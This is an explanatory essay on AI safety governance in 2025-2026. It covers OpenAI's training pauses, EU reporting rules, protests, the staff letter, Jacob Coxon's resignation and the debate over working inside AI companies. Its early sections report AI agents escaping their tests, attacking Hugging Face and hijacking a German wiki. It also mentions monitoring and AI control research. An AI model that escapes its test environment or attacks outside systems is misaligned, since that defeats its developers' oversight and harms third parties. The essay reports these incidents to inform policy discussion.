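Insiders probably had some influence, but the discussions that led to the pauses remain private. The best evidence comes from an earlier decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its role in the attack, describes how staff trying out another model noticed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused their access to that model until it had developed better tests, although no outsider had demanded this. Earlier safety work also mattered, because researchers had spent years developing ways to monitor chains of thought, which gave OpenAI a method it could extend in August.

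METR's researchers cannot have caused OpenAI's first halt, because they first arrived on 29 July, after the company had begun stopping work. They published eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. But they gave OpenAI two private reports in August, which may have influenced its repairs, and OpenAI says their findings informed its own report.

Political pressure was growing at the same time. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reported that by 10 August American lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Two Democrats in Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan said the company refused to answer, and he promised hearings if Democrats won the House, which they did in November. The word "pacing" in OpenAI's August announcement also echoed the Pacing the Frontier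 letter, which AI researchers had signed after the attack. These pressures may have made OpenAI more willing to announce the pause and to describe it as a matter of principle.

In September, OpenAI stopped the affected run before the public knew about the incident. The direct cause was another escape, in which an agent only questioned a chatbot. Without the July attack and the scrutiny that followed, the company might have fixed the gap and carried on, roughly as it had in early July, when it rebuilt a failed service and restarted the tests within days.

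The legal threats mostly came after the decisions. Alabama issued its subpoena after the first pause, and California issued its own when the second pause was nearly over. European law may have had more effect on disclosure. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. Fortune (2026) reported that in September the European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked.

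On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The investigations could lead to fines. But The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests like the ones in which OpenAI's agents escaped. If they are right, European regulators could act against a dangerous product but not against such tests.

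## Protests, a staff letter and a public resignation, 2025 and 2026

People who lack regulators' power to fine a company or take it to court often appeal to the public instead, and the response depends partly on who they are. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners protested outside AI companies' offices, more than a thousand employees signed a letter, and a researcher resigned with a warning that drew over 100 million views. There is little sign that any of these appeals made a company give up something it wanted.

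### Protests outside the companies

In 2025, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, focused on a narrow complaint about Google. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March but published no safety report on it until 16 April. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, Google had promised to be open about how it assesses its models' risks, including any role governments and other outsiders play in those assessments.

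On 30 June protesters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise, as TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). They wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to say which outsiders had tested each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

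Google had published the missing report before the protest, so the campaign could affect only later models. In November 2025, Google published a safety report alongside Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI may have had some influence on that decision, since the request was easy to meet and the criticism was embarrassing. But Google had signed the EU's code of practice that summer, which requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model.

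The hunger strikers of September 2025 asked for much more. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks, demanding that the company stop racing to build AGI. Agreeing would have meant giving up its main business, and Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly.

In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to stop too. A spokesperson told The Verge that safety was a top priority, but Hassabis did not make the promise. Trazzi ended his strike after a week on medical advice.

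A year later, in September 2026, Hassabis publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, which was closer to what the London strikers had wanted (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). But he did so after a summer of alarming incidents, and a public statement is only the second step on the scale of outcomes. There is no evidence that either hunger strike changed a decision at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

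The march in San Francisco in July 2026 also had no known effect on any company. An effect would be very hard to detect, because OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack that month and the companies' own employees published a letter. The protesters may have made that letter look moderate by comparison (a radical flank effect), but nobody has measured this.

### What the employees asked for

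Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

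The signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask any company to do so now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on the day of publication, with these totals:

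| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% |

The 191 Google employees who signed made up only about 0.1% of its workforce, though most of its staff do not build frontier models. The total number of signatures passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by September.

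Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and two senior figures at Google, Anca Dragan and Jasjeet Sekhon. In 2018, by contrast, Google's staff had addressed their letter about Project Maven to their chief executive.

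OpenAI endorsed the letter almost at once. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, more than seven weeks before the letter. The employees therefore seem unlikely to have changed their leaders' minds. They used what Burris calls supportive voice, which managers seldom punish. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names.

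### Why they asked the government

The signers gave competition as their reason, writing that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off. The invented scores below show the choice facing one of two rival companies, with higher scores better for that company.

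| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by racing, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. If employees persuaded only their own company to slow down, its score would fall from 1 to 0 and the rival would keep racing.

Suppose instead that both companies have agreed to slow down, and that an inspector has a probability *q* of catching one that secretly races. If the penalty is *F* points, cheating stops being worthwhile when

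*q* × *F* > 1

With a penalty of five points, the inspector would need to catch more than one cheat in five. The technical tools the signers wanted could raise *q*, for example by showing what a company uses its chips for. Governance tools would set *F*. An employer can't inspect or punish its rivals, but governments can.

The US government had also recently held back AI models, which no staff petition had done. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

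Still, employees could have asked their employers to act. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The signers could also have asked for the conditional promise that the London hunger strikers wanted.

Such promises would be more useful if the scores in the table were wrong. An executive who fears a catastrophe may prefer slowing down together to racing ahead alone, in which case the 4 in the table should be a 2. The company would then be willing to slow down if it trusted its rival to do the same, and a public promise could help build that trust. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer also showed that a company could stop some training alone, at least briefly.

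In September, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern, which the letter had expressed. The letter probably did not cause OpenAI's first pause, because the company had begun stopping work before the letter appeared, and Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced it to pause. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a pause in some evaluations at Anthropic, which is a much smaller step than pausing training.

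OpenAI also kept building stronger models. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, it began training one it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed the letter, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving the company. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic.

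Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He said OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged researchers at both companies to consider calling for "different conditions" instead of just carrying on with their work.

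The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports over 115 million views for the main post, which may include repeat views by the same person.

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's warning was not new. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned in February saying that the "world is in peril", but drew much less attention. By September, several companies' models had broken into real computer systems, which made Coxon's fears easier to believe. The Wall Street Journal also published an exclusive about him the same day.

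Coxon had also given up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company as well.

Two Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with Coxon without resigning, which made it difficult to dismiss him as an unhappy newcomer. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he also said the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

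But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was afraid that it would have to later. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, OpenAI could end the scandal by changing a contract. Coxon's complaint was about competition between AI companies, which Anthropic could not fix by correcting a single document. Anthropic also lost only one researcher, who had been there for four months.

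### The response in Congress

Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, called for a special session of Congress on AI, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Coxon had resigned only two days earlier, so he is very unlikely to have started that effort, though he may have made it more urgent. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that his resignation had added to the alarm about AI.

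The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Another proposal would have involved federal courts when the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe. California's SB 53 gives officials no such power. But the senators were also considering whether to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, so safety advocates could have lost protections they already had.

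President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were enough. The next day two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as still far from agreement.

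By the end of the month the main talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement, and he expected no committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The New York City Council was considering a package of AI safety bills, and its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. Coxon was due to appear at a hearing on 5 October beside representatives of the big AI companies (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)). In Britain, the politician Darren Jones responded to the row by calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Coxon had changed what politicians were talking about, but three weeks after he resigned, Congress was no closer to passing a law.

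### What Anthropic did

Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM reports that the company also pointed to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from which it had, seven months earlier, removed the promise to pause. A spokesperson said Anthropic would support a "lawful, verifiable" way for the industry to pace the release of powerful models.

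On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but Amodei had been moving in this direction for months. Anthropic proposed a pause mechanism in June, he signed the staff letter in July, and on 31 August Anthropic published a post about improving its alignment and security work (cited in Casar 2026). Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". Coxon may have led him to publish sooner or to write more forcefully.

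AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay appeared. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, linked the fall to Amodei's appeal. Optimism about AI had driven most of the stock market's gains over the previous year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so Amodei was risking money by publishing the essay. The shares fell because investors thought companies might slow down, but the fall does not show that any company did.

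There is no evidence that Anthropic delayed a model, stopped a training run or gave its safety teams more computing power because of Coxon. Amodei's essay also called for independent auditors to check AI companies. The Financial Times had recently reported that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The British government said the institute still worked closely with the company.

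### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

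Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Such a broad group is hard to dismiss as one faction. But Anthropic also has less idea what would satisfy its critics, because signers can agree that the company's conduct doesn't match its warnings and still want opposite remedies. An accelerationist might be content if Anthropic stopped issuing the warnings.

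The signers chose a moment when Anthropic needed investors' trust. Nolan notes that before Anthropic can sell shares to the public, it has to publish a prospectus disclosing its business risks, perhaps including existential ones. Anthropic's reputation for caution also made it an obvious target, which is consistent with King's research on boycotts. But King and Soule's study of protests gives little reason to expect investors to react strongly to a complaint about danger to the public.

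By early December, Anthropic had shown no sign of changing a decision because of the statement. Amodei's December proposal for a legal speed limit addresses the signers' main accusation, but he had been calling for a slower pace since September, and the limit would not bind Anthropic unless legislators adopted it.

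## Arguments for working inside AI companies and for pressing from outside

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to warn the public about the race between AI companies. Evan Hubinger agreed with much of the warning and kept his job there. People who worry about AI have debated for years whether to work inside AI companies or press them from outside, mostly as a question of career advice.

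In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that even safety researchers should stay away from the leading companies. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, replied that a job there, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Later that year, after OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, 80,000 Hours became more cautious. It still thought some safety, security and policy jobs at AI companies were among the most useful anywhere, but it told readers to avoid most other jobs there unless they greatly trusted the company's leaders.

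80,000 Hours is not a neutral judge because it has indirect ties to Anthropic. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later led the rewrite of the company's safety policy.

### Access and early influence

A safety researcher at an AI company can study models that outsiders can't use, with far more computing power than most nonprofits can afford. An employee can also get ideas into the product more easily, because an outsider who invents a better safeguard needs someone at the company to read about it, like it and have time to build it.

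Employees also know about unreleased models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, outsiders would have even less to examine, and employees might be the only people who could report a problem.

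Outsiders can reply that some of the most useful safety ideas came from them. METR's team proposed the first safety frameworks, and Redwood Research pioneered AI control, a set of methods for stopping a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. But someone inside a company had to adopt these ideas. That is a good reason for some, but not most, safety researchers to work at one.

*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes a broader case for staff power. An AI specialist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Companies paid the best researchers $5 million or more a year and could not easily replace them. These researchers influence what a company builds and how it tests a model, long before executives consider a release. The essay suggests that they could also demand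 a board seat or a formal staff body to advise executives.

The essay concedes that leaders control the training budgets and that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Staff power also doesn't always help safety. In one of the essay's examples, a 2023 staff revolt brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, and the directors most inclined to check him then left the board. If AI takes over much of the research, as employees warned in *Pacing the Frontier*, companies will also depend less on those 100 people.

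Advocates also disagree about whom an employee should try to convince. Some would focus only on the few people who make a particular decision. Others want the whole staff to understand the danger, because nobody knows in advance who will face the important decision. The Hugging Face attack supports the second view, because on-call staff found the agents' message board in June 2026 and let the test continue.

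### The chance to warn others

Employees may be the first to see a danger, and they can tell regulators or the public. Joe Rogero, a former reliability engineer who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that this justifies taking a job at an AI company. He expects companies to show their most sensitive information only to senior staff, so a newcomer may never see it. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive work. They may also wait too long for the right moment. Evidence that alarms an engineer may not convince a legislator.

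Coxon's resignation is a partial answer. He was a newcomer with no dramatic secret to reveal, but his warning drew worldwide attention. However, recent incidents had made it easier to believe.

Employees may also keep quiet to protect the influence that made the job seem worthwhile. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department after interviewing more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading AI companies. Many of those who shared concerns thought they would probably lose their say in later decisions if they spoke publicly. This reasoning can keep an employee quiet for years, because there is always another important decision ahead.

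### Safety work that helps the product

Ellen argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build more useful products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Many researchers consider this an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Ellen adds that visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic staff and win over politicians, while other engineers add complexity to the models faster than anyone can learn to contain them.

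Defenders of safety jobs reply that some overlap is unavoidable, because a model that doesn't deceive its users is both safer and more useful. They would compare how much a project improves safety with how much it speeds up AI development. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, but nobody has measured either effect well.

A safety project's cost is a rough guide to whether the company would have done it without safety advocates. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 uses so much extra computing power that it is hard to dismiss as ordinary product development. A project that makes a model both safer and more popular could be just as valuable, but the company would probably have funded it anyway.

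### Who would take the job instead

The gain from taking a job is the difference between what you would do in it and what the person hired instead of you would do. In this invented example, a year's work scores positive points if it reduces the risk from AI and negative points if it increases that risk.

| Job | You | The runner-up | Gain if you take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at an AI company | 10 | 7 | 3 |
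| Testing models at a nonprofit | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Building stronger models at an AI company | −8 | −6 | −2 |

The company's safety job is the most useful of the three, but you would do more good at the nonprofit, where the next-best candidate is much weaker. This could easily happen, because far more people want to join AI companies' safety teams than the teams can hire.

The company presumably chose you for the third job because you are better at it than the next candidate, so its models would improve faster with you there. This weakens the defense people sometimes give, that someone else would do the job anyway. One commenter on Ellen's post still recommends such jobs, arguing that colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried safety specialist. In the example, your arguments for caution would have to do more than two points of good to outweigh the faster progress.

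The result also depends on who else applies. The case for any one person to take the safety job gets stronger as more safety-minded candidates follow Ellen's advice and stay away. If most of them did, and the runner-up were worth only 2 points, taking the job would gain 8 points, more than the nonprofit job would.

Ellen answers that people should not treat this as an individual decision. If a whole community publicly refused to work for the companies, it would withdraw an endorsement that helps them recruit, a benefit the table leaves out. But the refusal would have to be large and visible, like the 2023 threat by OpenAI's staff to leave together. The table also leaves out what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up takes the nonprofit job you turned down, the two of you have swapped jobs, and the net gain depends on which of you suits each job better.

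### Whether the job changes the person

Ellen warns that it is hard to keep your own judgment while working long hours among people paid by the same company. 80,000 Hours largely agrees, noting that companies often reward staff for staying several years, so some people stay after they think they should leave. A new employee who hopes to change colleagues' minds is also one person among hundreds or thousands, and those colleagues will influence the new employee too.

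This is harder to notice because companies tend to hire people who believe in their plans, and those who stop believing are more likely to leave. So if nearly everyone at a company thinks it is acting responsibly, their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

Still, an employee who becomes less worried may have learned something true rather than lost independence, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Not all employees become less worried. Hubinger gave his public warning while leading alignment work at Anthropic, though a critic could reply that he also kept working there.

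Safety advocates who take jobs at AI companies can keep close friends outside the company and live on much less than they earn. Before they start, they can write down what would make them leave. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of its promise to pause would have had to reconsider in February 2026, when it dropped the promise. Advocates can also give away the difference between the company's pay and a nonprofit's. If they would no longer want the job on those terms, the pay was part of their motive.

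### Rogero's test and the pauses of 2026

Rogero judged companies by whether they would notice that their safety efforts were failing and stop building bigger models until they understood them better. Before the pauses of 2026, he wrote that every major company failed this test. He also thought that nobody entering the field could slow AI development from inside, because competition and the need for investment would overwhelm them.

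OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows that a leading company can stop some of its most important training without going out of business. It doesn't show that safety staff can bring about such a pause, because the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI strong reasons of its own to stop. The company resumed training after improving security and monitoring, without having found out how to give its models the right goals.

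The September pause comes closer to passing the test. OpenAI stopped because its safety case no longer held, which is the kind of failure Rogero wanted companies to notice. But it resumed after closing that particular gap.

Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The delay was a sacrifice, but it is not clear who asked for it.

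Rogero's test also leaves out less visible influence, such as the earlier monitoring research that OpenAI drew on when it tightened its controls in August. Rogero supports many kinds of alignment research and objects mainly to doing it at companies racing to build more powerful AI.

### What staff say about raising concerns

There is little good survey evidence on whether staff at the leading companies feel able to raise concerns. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and of losing equity (40%).

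The 82% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the question covered concerns about capability or accuracy as well as safety. An engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demonstration would count. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. Without similar figures for other industries, the survey can't show that AI companies are unusually bad.

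AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has developed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and covers what stops them from speaking up. The survey is anonymous, so it includes questions about industry details that only employees should be able to answer. Participation is voluntary, so people with complaints may be more likely to respond.

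AIWI also reports that in most of the AI and technology whistleblower cases it has collected, the person first raised the concern internally, and usually went outside only after that failed. *Call on AI Companies* reports a similar pattern in American financial regulation, where three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the problem within their organisation. Neither source can show how often internal complaints work, because someone whose company fixes the problem has no reason to go outside.

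Companies differ in how they treat such complaints. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published in January, covers interns and outside contractors as well as employees, so it protects more people than California's SB 53 does. But OpenAI can rewrite its own policy, and nine months after publishing it, the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that another company, which it does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking employees whether they wanted internal whistleblower channels.

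LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that an older California law protects workers who report violations of any law, but not those who report serious dangers that don't break any law. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so the older law probably also protects an engineer who reports that one of these developers broke its framework.

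### Combining the two

Outside evaluators can see some of what employees see without working for the company. But they need the company's permission for this access, as METR did at OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators who fear losing it feel a milder form of the pressure that employees feel.

The employee who deals with the evaluators takes a bigger personal risk, as Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal from OpenAI suggests. A written agreement on what the employee may share, signed before the work begins, would be safer than leaving each decision to them.

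Former employees have no job to lose, and they know how a company makes decisions. Several helped explain OpenAI's restructuring to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But they may still have to keep the company's secrets, and some still own its shares. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly when companies release new models every few months.

Employees can also use outside standards without contacting anyone outside the company. An engineer can point out that the law requires the company to follow its safety framework. This works only if the rule is specific. If the company has written only that it "may consider" a pause, she has almost nothing to cite. Former employees are well placed to tell legislators which phrases executives could most easily evade.
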